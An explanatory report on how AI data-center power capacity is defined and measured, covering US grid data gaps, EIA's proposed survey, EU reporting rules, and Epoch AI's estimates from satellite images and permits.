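# Measuring AI data-center capacity and its effects on power grids, communities and compute governance

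## What data-center capacity means and how it is counted

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computer servers and the electrical and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Companies have long used data centers to store files, host websites and process payments. In the 2020s they began building data centers for artificial intelligence, which use more power and are filled with AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs that do the calculations to train and run AI models. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that all US data centers together used about 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total. Its central forecast for 2030 is 649 terawatt-hours, or 11.8%.

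Growth on that scale concerns the people who plan power grids and set electricity rates, as well as governments that want to know who holds how much computing power. They all need to know how large data centers are. Developers, utilities and journalists usually state a site's size in units of electric power, such as 300 megawatts or one gigawatt, and call it the site's capacity. But "capacity" has several meanings, so two correct figures for the same site can differ by a factor of two.

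### From the grid to the chips

Most data centers draw their electricity from the grid. Power plants feed high-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it on to homes and most businesses. A utility runs the lines in an area, bills the customers there, and often owns power plants too. Dominion Energy, for instance, serves the world's largest data-center market, in Virginia, according to a letter by Blackwell (2026), the director of its data-center practice. In much of the United States, a grid operator balances supply and demand across a wider region. PJM does this for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC, and ERCOT does it for most of Texas.

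Grids store little electricity, so planners have to size power plants and lines for peak demand, the highest level of demand in a year or season. Some grid operators, including PJM, use capacity auctions to pay power plants in advance for being available in a future year. PJM's reliability requirement is its forecast of peak demand plus a safety margin. A higher forecast of data-center demand therefore increases the supply PJM must secure, and can raise its price, before the new data centers have drawn any power.

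A large data center usually connects to the grid through a nearby substation, where transformers lower the voltage. Inside the building, more equipment converts the current into the form that servers need. If the grid fails, batteries supply power until the backup generators, which are usually diesel, start. Each conversion loses some power as heat. The servers turn almost all the power they receive into heat, and the fans, pumps and chillers that carry it outside also use electricity.

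The accelerators thus account for only part of the power a site draws. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits, uses fixed ratios to estimate the rest. Its *Methodology* puts the power needed by all the computing equipment, including ordinary processors, memory and networking, at about 1.74 times that of the accelerators alone, based on the specifications of one Nvidia system with 72 GPUs in a rack. Cooling, conversion losses and lighting add another 20% to that total at sites of the largest cloud companies and 40% elsewhere, unless Epoch AI has better evidence for a particular site. With these ratios, a facility needs 2.1 to 2.4 watts for every watt its accelerators use.

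AI data centers differ from ordinary ones mainly in how much power each server uses. Smith and colleagues expect AI servers to make up nearly 40% of the servers running in the United States in 2030 and to use 84% of all server electricity. Because these servers produce so much heat in a small space, operators turn to liquid cooling, with equipment on the roof or around the walls that is visible in satellite images. The distinction between the two types of data center is not sharp, since a campus can hold both kinds of server and some AI work runs on servers with no accelerators. Most published totals cover data centers of every kind, not just those used for AI.

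### Power, energy and PUE

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the total it uses over time. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. A site that draws a steady 100 MW for a year (8,760 hours) uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.88 terawatt-hours (TWh). The substation and lines must be large enough for the power a site draws, while the amount of fuel that power plants burn depends on the energy it uses. A site that draws 100 MW half the time and stands idle the rest therefore needs the same substation as one that draws 100 MW constantly.

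The usual measure of overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses over a period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Smith and colleagues estimate that the US average was 1.45 in 2024, which means that facilities used 0.45 kilowatt-hours on everything else for each kilowatt-hour of computing. Facilities that serve AI equipment have a much lower PUE, about 1.145. PUE averages over cool nights as well as hot afternoons, so it is the wrong ratio for sizing a grid connection. Epoch AI instead uses peak PUE, the maximum power of the facility divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. The overheads of 20% and 40% given above come from peak PUEs of 1.2 and 1.4.

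### One site, several capacities

"Capacity" usually means one of three things. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, or is designed to draw at most, excluding cooling and other building loads. Engineers also call the design maximum nameplate capacity. Facility power includes those other loads. Interconnection capacity is the most power the site's operator has requested or is allowed to draw from the grid, and it normally includes a margin above facility power.

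An example shows how much these measures of capacity can differ. Suppose a cloud company builds a site with 100 MW of IT power and asks the utility for a connection 25% larger than the site's facility power.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators alone | 100 MW ÷ 1.74 | 57 MW |
| IT power | design load of the computing equipment | 100 MW |
| Facility power | 100 MW × peak PUE of 1.2 | 120 MW |
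| Interconnection capacity | 120 MW × 1.25 | 150 MW |
| Average draw | 50% of 150 MW | 75 MW |
| Highest draw on the meter | 75 MW ÷ 0.85 | 88 MW |

For the same data center, the developer might announce 150 MW, an analyst who counts chips would arrive at 100 MW, and the utility would never record demand above 88 MW. These figures are all correct but use different definitions of capacity. Estimates for real sites also contain errors. Epoch AI had six sources on the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus that OpenAI uses. Even after conversion to facility power, their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW. Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

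### Why a busy data center uses half its connection

The last two rows of the table use two percentages that people often confuse. Capacity utilization is a site's average draw divided by its interconnection capacity. Smith and colleagues put it at around 50% and warn that it is poorly documented. Load factor is the average draw divided by the site's own highest draw. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) gives a load factor of 80–90% for data centers and 30–40% for homes. The consultancy E3 produced that study with funding from a data-center developer.

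Data centers can draw power steadily while using far less than they have contracted for, as Dominion's figures show. *Data Center Forecasting* (Blackwell, 2025), a set of slides from September 2025, gives the utility's data centers a load factor (average demand as a share of peak demand) of about 90%. It also forecasts a billing demand (the peak that the utility charges for) of roughly 4.2 GW in 2025, compared with about 8.9 GW in service contracts. Peak demand would therefore be about 47% of contracted capacity, and average demand, at 90% of that peak, would be about 42%.

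The gap has two main causes. Operators keep spare electrical capacity, called redundancy, so that a fault or a repair does not stop the servers, and new sites take years to fill. According to Blackwell, cloud companies need three to five years to grow into their capacity, and colocation companies, which rent out space to other firms, need five to seven. Dominion's 42% reflects both causes, and it probably understates what a full site would use because so many of Virginia's data centers are still growing.

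Server utilization measures computing activity as a share of the most a server could do. Smith and colleagues assume 80% for servers that train models and only 20% by 2030 for servers that answer users' requests, because companies need enough of the latter to handle the busiest moments of the day. Power use does not fall in proportion to activity. An idle AI server still draws about 20% of its rated power, the maximum that the manufacturer specifies, and some industry experts told the Berkeley researchers that the share could reach 50% where operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. Low server utilization therefore does not show that a site uses an equally low share of its grid connection.

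### The stages of a project

Many published capacity totals consist mostly of sites that do not exist yet. A developer typically announces a project, obtains permits (including for the building and the backup generators' exhaust), builds the site, connects it to the grid and then switches on the servers, but the order can vary. Some sites start up on their own power plants, known as behind-the-meter generation, and connect to the grid later. Large campuses open one building at a time, so a single project can have one hall in operation before construction has started on another.

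Texas shows what this does to a total. In April 2026, requests to ERCOT from large loads, meaning customers big enough to need their own grid study, came to 445.8 GW. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks the figure down by stage:

- 321 GW had no studies on file with ERCOT;
- 93.7 GW was under ERCOT's review;
- 22 GW had met the study requirements;
- 3.2 GW had approval to switch on but was not yet operating;
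- 5.9 GW was running.

Data centers make up roughly 90% of the requests. Counting only operating sites gives a figure 1.3% as large as counting every request does.

Both ends of that range are less firm than they look. Billo's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), a presentation for ERCOT's board meeting that same month, put the total at about 410 GW. The backlog may explain some of the difference, since in March ERCOT was still processing 137 new requests for about 140 GW. ERCOT counts operating loads by adding up the highest draw it has ever recorded for each one, even though those peaks fell on different days. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), from March, also gives a stricter measure, the highest combined draw at any one moment of the month, which was 3,801 MW for customers with approval to switch on 9,042 MW.

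Dominion sorts its projects by contract, which shows how much each customer has at stake. Under an engineering letter, the customer pays a $250,000 deposit for a study and can still withdraw. Under a construction letter, the customer must repay whatever the utility has spent if the project is cancelled. The customer must sign the last contract, the electric service agreement, to get a meter. As of July 2025, Blackwell counted 30.1 GW under engineering letters, 7.1 GW under construction letters and 9.8 GW under service agreements, some of which only reach their full size in 2028. Dominion gives investors the total, 47 GW. The same customers' demand at the hour of the regional peak was 4 GW. *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the total was above 48 GW in December 2025 and grew by more than 5 GW in the following months.

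### From terawatt-hours to gigawatts

Forecasters often work in energy and grid planners in power, so somebody has to convert. The forecast of 649 TWh for 2030, which Smith and colleagues derive from a model of chip and server shipments, makes a good example. Dividing by the hours in a year gives the average draw:

649 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 74 GW

That step is plain arithmetic. The next one needs an assumption about capacity utilization, and the Berkeley researchers use 50%:

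74 GW ÷ 0.50 ≈ 148 GW of interconnection capacity

At 70%, a level that operators might reach with less redundant designs, the same energy needs far less:

74 GW ÷ 0.70 ≈ 106 GW

The 42 GW difference is a drop of 29% and is about ten times the peak demand of all the data centers that Dominion serves. The drop is larger than the 20% gap between the Berkeley forecast and the lowest energy figure in the study, which combines every pessimistic assumption about chips, their lifetimes and their workloads. The estimate could also be too low. At the 42% that Dominion's figures imply, the country would need about 176 GW of connections.

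Energy use can also change while capacity stays the same. In one Berkeley scenario, servers that answer users' requests run at heavier loads and are less efficient when idle, which raises consumption in 2030 to 782 TWh. The equipment is the same, so the connections remain at 148 GW and their utilization rises to about 60%.

E3's *Load Growth Is Here to Stay, but Are Data Centers?* (2024) instead converts energy into capacity with a load factor of 86%. Applied to 649 TWh, that gives 86 GW, little more than half of Berkeley's 148 GW. The lower figure is an estimate of peak metered demand, while Berkeley's is the size of the connections. The lower figure is the better starting point for estimating how many power plants the country needs, though some of those plants will be on the data centers' own land and never serve the grid.

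## Why there is no official count

Utilities meter the electricity that data centers take from the grid so they can bill for it, but no public body collects the readings, identifies which come from data centers and adds them up. *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt, 2026), a Congressional Research Service guide, cites the lack of comprehensive consumption statistics as one reason estimates of current demand vary.

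Even the Berkeley estimate of 192 TWh for 2024 comes from a model. Smith and colleagues built the model on data from three commercial research firms (Omdia, S&P Global and the International Data Corporation) and asked equipment makers and data-center owners to comment on their assumptions. Utilities, data-center operators and the companies that rent space from them each hold part of the data that would replace the model, and each has reasons to keep its part private.

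### What utilities know

Utilities generally do not release a customer's electricity use without the customer's consent. Publishing a combined total protects customers only if it covers enough of them. If a county has two data centers and the utility publishes their combined use, each operator can subtract its own and learn the other's. Dominion can publish a total for the data centers it serves because there are so many, but a rural utility with a single large campus would reveal that customer's use by doing the same.

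Federal statistics do not provide a count of data-center capacity. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, collects electricity sales each year on Form EIA-861. According to EIA's instructions, companies that generate, deliver or sell power fill in the form for each operating company as a whole. They divide their sales into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation. Most data centers fall under commercial, along with offices, shops, schools and hospitals. A jump in a state's commercial sales may well come from new data centers, but the form does not list their electricity use separately.

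Separating AI from other computing is harder still, because a utility's meter covers a whole building or campus, whatever mix of servers it holds. The same accelerators may also train a model one week and answer users' questions the next. Maksimov (2026), in *Information Is Power*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes how power demand during training can jump or fall in under a second, while demand from answering users is steadier and follows the time of day. Someone with very detailed readings could perhaps tell the two apart, but annual sales figures lack that detail.

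Utility sales also leave out electricity from behind-the-meter plants. Lawson and colleagues cite an analysis by the research firm Cleanview that found developers intended to use such plants for about 25% of planned data-center capacity. By mid-2026, only 2 GW of these plants were running, or 2.2% of the announced total, which works out to about 91 GW. Running continuously for a year, 2 GW would produce about 17.5 TWh, equal to 9% of the Berkeley estimate for 2024, so the omission is still modest. If developers build even a quarter of what they have announced, utility sales will become a poor measure of data-center electricity use.

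### What companies keep to themselves

Large technology companies publish their electricity use, but usually as one figure for the whole organization. Maksimov points out that Amazon's total can include its warehouses and grocery stores. A 2024 study that Maksimov cites examined 13 major operators of AI data centers. Only Meta and Apple regularly reported their data centers' electricity use separately, and only Google had disclosed how much its AI hardware used.

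Companies are more guarded about the number and type of their chips, which they regard as trade secrets. A rival that knew these details could work out how large a model the company could train, or how many users it could serve. In colocation buildings, the landlord and the tenant may also each have only part of the information. The landlord knows how much power each tenant has rented and how much the building draws, while the tenant knows which servers it has installed and how heavily it uses them. Landlords' contracts also often forbid them to name their tenants.

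Before a site opens, even the owner's identity may be secret. A company looking for land commonly asks local officials and the utility to sign nondisclosure agreements, and the project goes by a code name in public documents. A newly formed company then buys the land and applies for permits. Google used one called Sharka LLC for a site in Midlothian, Texas, and Meta used Laidley LLC for its campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Companies do this partly to keep landowners from raising their prices and to hide expansion plans from competitors. The practice causes resentment among residents and makes data centers harder to count. A company may ask about the same project in several counties, so an analyst who sees three code names and three unknown companies cannot tell whether there are three data centers or one.

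### The attempts to count in the United States

EIA first tried to make large computing sites report their electricity use with a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose power demand resembles that of data centers. In January 2024 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that must clear federal questionnaires, gave the survey emergency approval, which let EIA skip the usual public comment period. The mining company Riot Platforms and a trade group, the Texas Blockchain Council, sued in February. They argued that no emergency existed, and that answering would expose confidential business information and cost them money they could never recover. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey. EIA settled within days, agreeing to destroy the answers it had received and start again with an ordinary comment period.

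The agency took a slower approach to data centers. On March 25, 2026, EIA (2026) announced three voluntary pilot studies, using web questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site. The questions covered energy sources, electricity consumption, site characteristics, servers and cooling.

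On the same day, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, urged EIA to conduct a mandatory annual survey. In a letter published by Warren's office, they cited the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which allows the agency to demand data from facilities engaged in major energy consumption. EIA's administrator, Tristan Abbey, replied on April 9 that the pilots had to be voluntary because they ran under a general clearance for testing questionnaires, and that their results would not count as official statistics (EIA, 2026). EIA planned a second round in at least three more states and expected to finish both rounds by September 30. It would then develop a mandatory survey, this time with public notice and comment.

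On November 27, EIA gave notice of a proposed annual Data Center Energy Consumption Survey, Form EIA-872, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey would cover every US data center with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW. EIA expects 1,400 respondents and plans to run the survey in 2027, asking about the previous year. It would publish the results only in aggregate, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of answers given for statistical purposes. The public can comment until January 26, 2027, and the form then needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report.

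EIA did not list the questions in the notice or state whether companies would have to answer them, though Abbey's letter and the 1974 law make a mandatory survey likely. Voltgrid News found no published results from the pilots, so outsiders cannot yet tell how many of the 196 companies replied or which questions they could answer.

Congress may create a second way to collect the data, through the utilities. On December 1 the House gave final approval to an energy permitting bill and sent it to President Trump (Geman, 2026, *The House sent a bill to President Trump's desk*). 商傳媒 reports that the bill would make EIA revise Form 861 to cover sites with computing loads. Utilities already have the meter readings, so the revised form could produce figures quickly and without relying on the data centers' cooperation. It would still miss power from behind-the-meter plants, which a survey of the operators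 could capture.

### The European Union's scheme

The European Union has required data centers to report since 2024, which gives some idea of what a mandatory survey achieves. The rule covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, half the threshold EIA proposes, but exempts those used for defense and civil protection. Operators report every year to a European database, either directly or through their national government. They give each site's floor area, IT power, total energy use, IT equipment energy use, water intake, heat supplied for reuse and renewable energy use. They also give measures of server capacity, storage and data traffic. The European Commission uses these figures to calculate PUE and similar ratios for water, heat and renewable energy.

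The EU asks data centers for more information than is known about most American sites, but the public sees little of it. The Commission publishes totals and averages for countries and for the EU as a whole, and the rules require it and national governments to keep the figures for individual data centers confidential. The underlying law requires operators to publish information about their own sites, except for trade secrets. None of the reported items separates AI from other computing.

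Many operators did not report in the first round, so the first totals covered only part of the industry. An incomplete census can still produce a decent average PUE, although the operators who reply may be the more efficient ones. A national total requires estimates for the missing sites, which means returning to the kind of modeling the census was meant to replace. If EIA makes its own survey voluntary, it should expect an even lower response rate.

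### The argument over disclosure

Maksimov compares the present situation to the 1973 oil embargo, when the US government depended on figures that energy companies supplied voluntarily. Officials could not establish how severe the shortage was or where it was worst, and some of the public doubted it existed. Congress responded by creating an agency to collect and publish energy data, and in 1976 it set up the office that became EIA. Maksimov wants Congress to give EIA a similar task now, with mandatory reports that separate the electricity used by IT equipment, cooling and power delivery, and distinguish training from answering users.

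One argument for an official count is that grid operators that do not know how data centers behave have to plan for the worst, so they buy more supply and other customers pay higher prices. Researchers also lack a common base for their estimates. Maksimov notes that published figures for the energy needed to answer one language-model query range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours.

Senators Warren and Hawley care more about accountability. *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, presents the survey as a way to hold companies to their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs.

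These aims call for different kinds of disclosure. A grid operator needs to know how a particular site responds to a disturbance within seconds, and it can require that information, in confidence, as a condition of connecting the site. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, urged grid companies to collect detailed information on computing loads. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November NERC and PJM each sent proposals on such loads to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate transmission. 商傳媒 adds that the commission has approved a rule requiring utilities to enter customers of 50 MW or more in a registry of large loads. An annual total published a year late would add little for grid operators and regulators, though it would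 help forecasters a good deal.

EIA's proposal serves the senators' aim least well. Checking whether a company has paid for the power lines built to serve it requires figures for that company and its utility. A national survey whose answers are confidential by law cannot supply those figures, but a state regulator can demand them from the utilities it supervises.

Companies object to disclosure because of cost, security and competition. The cost objection is weak, at least for a form like EIA-872. According to Voltgrid News, EIA estimates the work at 12,200 hours a year for all respondents together, or $1.16 million. That comes to about nine hours and $830 per response, while even a 1 MW site can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a year on electricity. EIA may be underestimating the work, particularly for landlords who would have to ask their tenants about servers, but even ten times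 the estimate would not be a serious burden.

Security is a better reason for withholding a site's electrical layout or the details of its backup supply than for withholding its annual consumption. A large campus is visible in satellite images and its address is in the permit files, so an attacker would learn little more from knowing how much electricity it used last year.

The competitive objection is stronger, because a site's power use reveals its computing capacity. If a site's published peak were 240 MW, Epoch AI's ratio of 2.4 watts of facility power per watt of accelerators would imply 100 MW of accelerators, or about 100,000 chips at one kilowatt each. Figures for successive years would show how fast the owner was adding more. Outsiders already make such estimates for the largest campuses from images and permits, so secrecy protects much less there than at smaller sites and in shared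 buildings, where outsiders can't see who uses what. Publishing figures only for large sites, after a delay of a year or two, would avoid much of the commercial harm. EIA has taken the more cautious course of publishing no site figures.

### What the proposed survey would and would not reveal

If most operators respond, Form EIA-872 would produce the first national figure for data-center electricity use based on operators' own records. It would also show how far off the Berkeley model is, though the two totals should not match exactly. According to Maksimov, the 2024 edition of the Berkeley study counted equipment in small businesses, branch offices and telecommunications sites, much of which would fall below EIA's 1 MW threshold. A somewhat lower survey total would therefore not be evidence that the model overestimates electricity use.

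EIA has not yet decided what else the survey will ask. Its pilots asked about on-site generation, PUE and servers. If the survey keeps those questions, EIA could publish the first measured figure for the power that utility sales data omit, and replace the overheads that analysts now assume when converting between IT power and facility power. A national figure for AI would require another question about accelerators or types of work, which many landlords could not answer.

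The results will also be out of date by the time they appear. The Berkeley forecast implies growth of about 22% a year between 2024 and 2030. At that rate, even an accurate total for one year is 18% below the next year's. A record of past consumption would also omit sites under construction, which matter most to grid planners. The public would not learn from the survey who is behind a project with a code name, which companies use a building or how much power any one campus draws. Outsiders will still need satellite images, permits and utility filings to find those facts.

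## Estimating one site from satellite images and permits

Epoch AI's database, which opened in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub, is the best-documented public attempt to measure AI data centers one at a time. Epoch AI's researchers find a site, follow its construction in satellite images, look up its permits and estimate its power from its cooling equipment. In late 2026 the database covered 96 sites, which Epoch AI estimated had a combined 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power.

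### Finding and recognizing a site

The researchers first hear of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or commercial databases, and often have only a rough location. When the *New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of Madison County until they found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings on it matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. A search can also turn up other sites. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. If they can't find a site in the images, they use AI tools to search for a document with its address.

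Searching without such a lead is much harder. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, an analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's image annotations warns that many data centers look too generic to find from images alone. Searching is also expensive, since one recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

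From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Epoch AI relies on three features that together tell it apart:

- **Cooling equipment** stands around the building or on its roof, usually as rectangular units with fans on top.
- **Backup generators** form a row of smaller rectangular units along the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
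- **A substation** in the United States usually looks like a gray slab covered with boxes and cables.

Loading docks and trucks suggest a warehouse if none of this equipment is nearby. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst can identify the main features in images with 50-centimeter pixels but needs pixels smaller than 30 centimeters to make out the small fans on a chiller. The signs vary by country. In China and the United Arab Emirates, a substation may be inside its own building. A substation next to a data center may also serve other customers.

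### Dating construction

Large campuses open in stages, so Epoch AI estimates a start date for each building. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel covers ten meters, are sharp enough to show when a developer clears the land and roofs the buildings. The researchers buy sharper images to see finer details, but only a few per site. They fill the gaps with company statements and official filings.

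Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* describes how Epoch AI estimated when the first four buildings at the Texas campus began operating. In a September 26, 2025 image, Building 1 looked finished and had neat rows of parked cars beside it, while Building 2 was still surrounded by trucks and construction equipment. Four days later the developer, Crusoe, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch AI dated Building 1 to late September. It dated Building 2 to December 24, when a state filing said the interior work would be complete, and a January image was consistent with that date. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026 but had fewer cars outside. In late April Oracle, which owns the chips, wrote that 200 MW was operating. That is about the IT power of the first two buildings alone, so Epoch AI did not count Buildings 3 and 4 until May 23.

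The dates for the last two buildings rest on much less evidence. In March, Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had the previous September, about seven months before Building 3 began operating. Epoch AI applied the same interval and counted Buildings 7 and 8 as operating from November 1. A quarter of the 824 MW of IT power in its current record for Abilene therefore depends on this comparison.

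Drawing a continuous curve through such dates also requires guessing what happened between them. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart based on Epoch AI's data, connects consecutive observations with straight lines.

A few satellite images can be enough to check a company's account of its progress. The Federation's analyst did so for a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. On April 21, 2025, its builder, Khazna, reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steelwork did not near completion until August. The analyst concedes that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures." The schedule also slipped. In October 2024 Khazna had promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 its date for the first phase was December 2026.

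Epoch AI's own forecasts have also been optimistic. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that xAI's Colossus 2, in Memphis, would reach 1 GW of facility power in February 2026, and that Abilene would do so in July. By Epoch AI's later records, Colossus 2 reached that level between early April and mid-June, and Abilene reached it only when its last two buildings opened, around November. The first forecast was two to four months too early, and the second about four. In its data on construction speed, Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects a site to have reached a given level, so these dates will tend to be early.

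### Reading the permits

US developers typically need air, water and building permits, and many local governments post the documents online. The air permit is usually the most useful for estimating power. Diesel generators pollute when they run, so the developer has to state their number and size. Gas turbines also need an air permit. Permit applications can also include blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the street address and the owner's name. Tax agreements are another source, as with Crusoe's Goodnight campus in Texas.

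Permits are the best public evidence of what a company intends to build, while images show what it has built. The Federation's analyst reports that the permits for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis covered 15 gas turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35 in April 2025. By October, a satellite image showed 12.

The substations at the same site gave a rough check on its power supply. The local utility had labeled one of them 150 MW on a public image. A third, unlabeled substation was about the same size, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This is consistent with the utility's announced plans for an additional 150 MW at the site. But size is only an approximate guide, because the substation labeled 150 MW supplied 142 MW.

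### From fans to megawatts

In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI researcher Denain explains that the team wants to know a site's power first because they can work out its computing capacity and cost from it. Cooling is often the best visible clue to that power, because a site needs enough cooling to remove the heat from all the power it is designed to use.

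Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its visible features. For an air-cooled chiller, which blows outside air over coils, the main input is the number of fans. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, have a separate model. Once the researchers have a capacity per unit, they calculate:

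IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. Total cooling capacity should therefore lie between IT power and facility power.

Epoch AI uses default peak PUEs of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and 1.4 for others, based partly on published averages. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports 1.44 for data centers of 30 MW or more. For the same IT power, a PUE of 1.4 gives 17% more facility power than a PUE of 1.2.

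Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, shows the first part of the calculation. Next to one building the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. They could check this against a permit document, which put the towers' capacity at 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry rule of thumb, three gallons a minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, a unit equal to 4,396 watts of heat:

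144,480 gallons per minute ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 tons × 4,396 W ≈ 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%, so the researchers can evidently estimate a cooling tower's design size from its fans, at least for this type. The comparison does not test the conversion from cooling capacity to IT power, which gives a puzzling result at Omaha. With a peak PUE of 1.2, cooling of 210.5 MW should correspond to between 175 and 210 MW of IT power, but Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists only 79 MW for each building. Operators install spare towers so that they can repair one on a hot day, but the spare capacity would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Installed cooling is better treated as an upper limit on a building's IT power unless other evidence supports the higher figure.

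### Cross-checking at Abilene and Memphis

Epoch AI had an unusual amount of other evidence at Abilene. Its six sources on each building's power included direct reports, estimates from the cooling equipment and estimates from the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, Crusoe had disclosed that each building would hold 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, so the researchers could multiply that number by the server power needed per chip. They consider this method more reliable than counting fans, but companies seldom disclose the number of chips.

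Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of facility power per building, close to the bottom of the sources' range of 139 to 190 MW. This figure matches the IT power that Epoch AI was using at the time. The March 2026 version of its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) listed 421 MW of IT power for four buildings, or about 105 MW each, which multiplied by 1.4 gives 147 MW.

Better evidence came in September, when Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had gone to the customer. That is 103 MW per building, which matches the IT power Crusoe had reported earlier and is 2% below Epoch AI's March figure. Oracle and Crusoe are partners in the project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent measurements, but both should know the real number.

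Facility power is less certain, because neither company's figure can be used to check the assumed peak PUE. If the true peak PUE were 1.2, each building would need 124 MW instead of 144 MW, and the campus would need about 165 MW less. Epoch AI has some reason to keep its higher value, because Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which tend to need more power than evaporative cooling.

Colossus 2 offers a second test. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* records 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 2025, enough to support about 200 MW. SpaceX, whose AI business now owns the site, later reported in a securities filing that the first group of chips there had about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes that phrase to mean the servers alone and adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives 239 MW of IT power. The estimate from the chillers was about 16% too low, if Epoch AI read the filing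 correctly and xAI added no more chillers before the chips started up. By June 2026 the site's cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and its gas turbines about 900 MW, while Epoch AI's estimate based on the filing was 946 MW.

Researchers who weigh the sources separately at each site can use everything they know about it, but another team might reach a different answer from the same evidence. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) instead uses nine methods in a fixed order. It starts with reported IT power or a validated figure for the site, then turns to the number of racks, the floor space and the building. It uses the number of accelerators only when those are unavailable, and power figures with no clear definition come last. It applies a PUE only to figures for IT power, to avoid counting cooling twice. Anyone can repeat the procedure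 and get the same result, but at Abilene it would use only one of the six sources and ignore their broad agreement.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its model was almost exact in both. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate based on chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that value. These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the largest error was higher at first and the researchers then adjusted the model using the same reference data. A fair test would use sites whose data was not used in the adjustment.

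Larger errors are also possible because, according to manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity can range from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on operating conditions. An image does not show how fast a fan turns or how warm the water is. The Federation's analyst reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, against an expected capacity of 300 MW.

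Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of overall IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the database lists a site at 100 MW, there is roughly an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140 MW. These estimates are precise enough to distinguish a 100 MW site from a 300 MW one, but not to rank two sites that differ by 10%.

Adding up many sites reduces the relative error only if the errors at different sites are unrelated. If Epoch AI overestimates the fans at one site and underestimates them at another, the errors partly cancel. But if an assumption it uses for every site is wrong, such as the default peak PUE, none of the resulting error cancels in the total.

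### Where the method fails

The most serious known mistake was at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where the researchers mistook the large fans beside a building for evaporative cooling towers. Their model gave 1.5 GW, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers, which remove far less heat for the same fan area. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW of IT power, about a quarter of the original result, and no longer includes the cooling model in its evidence for the site.

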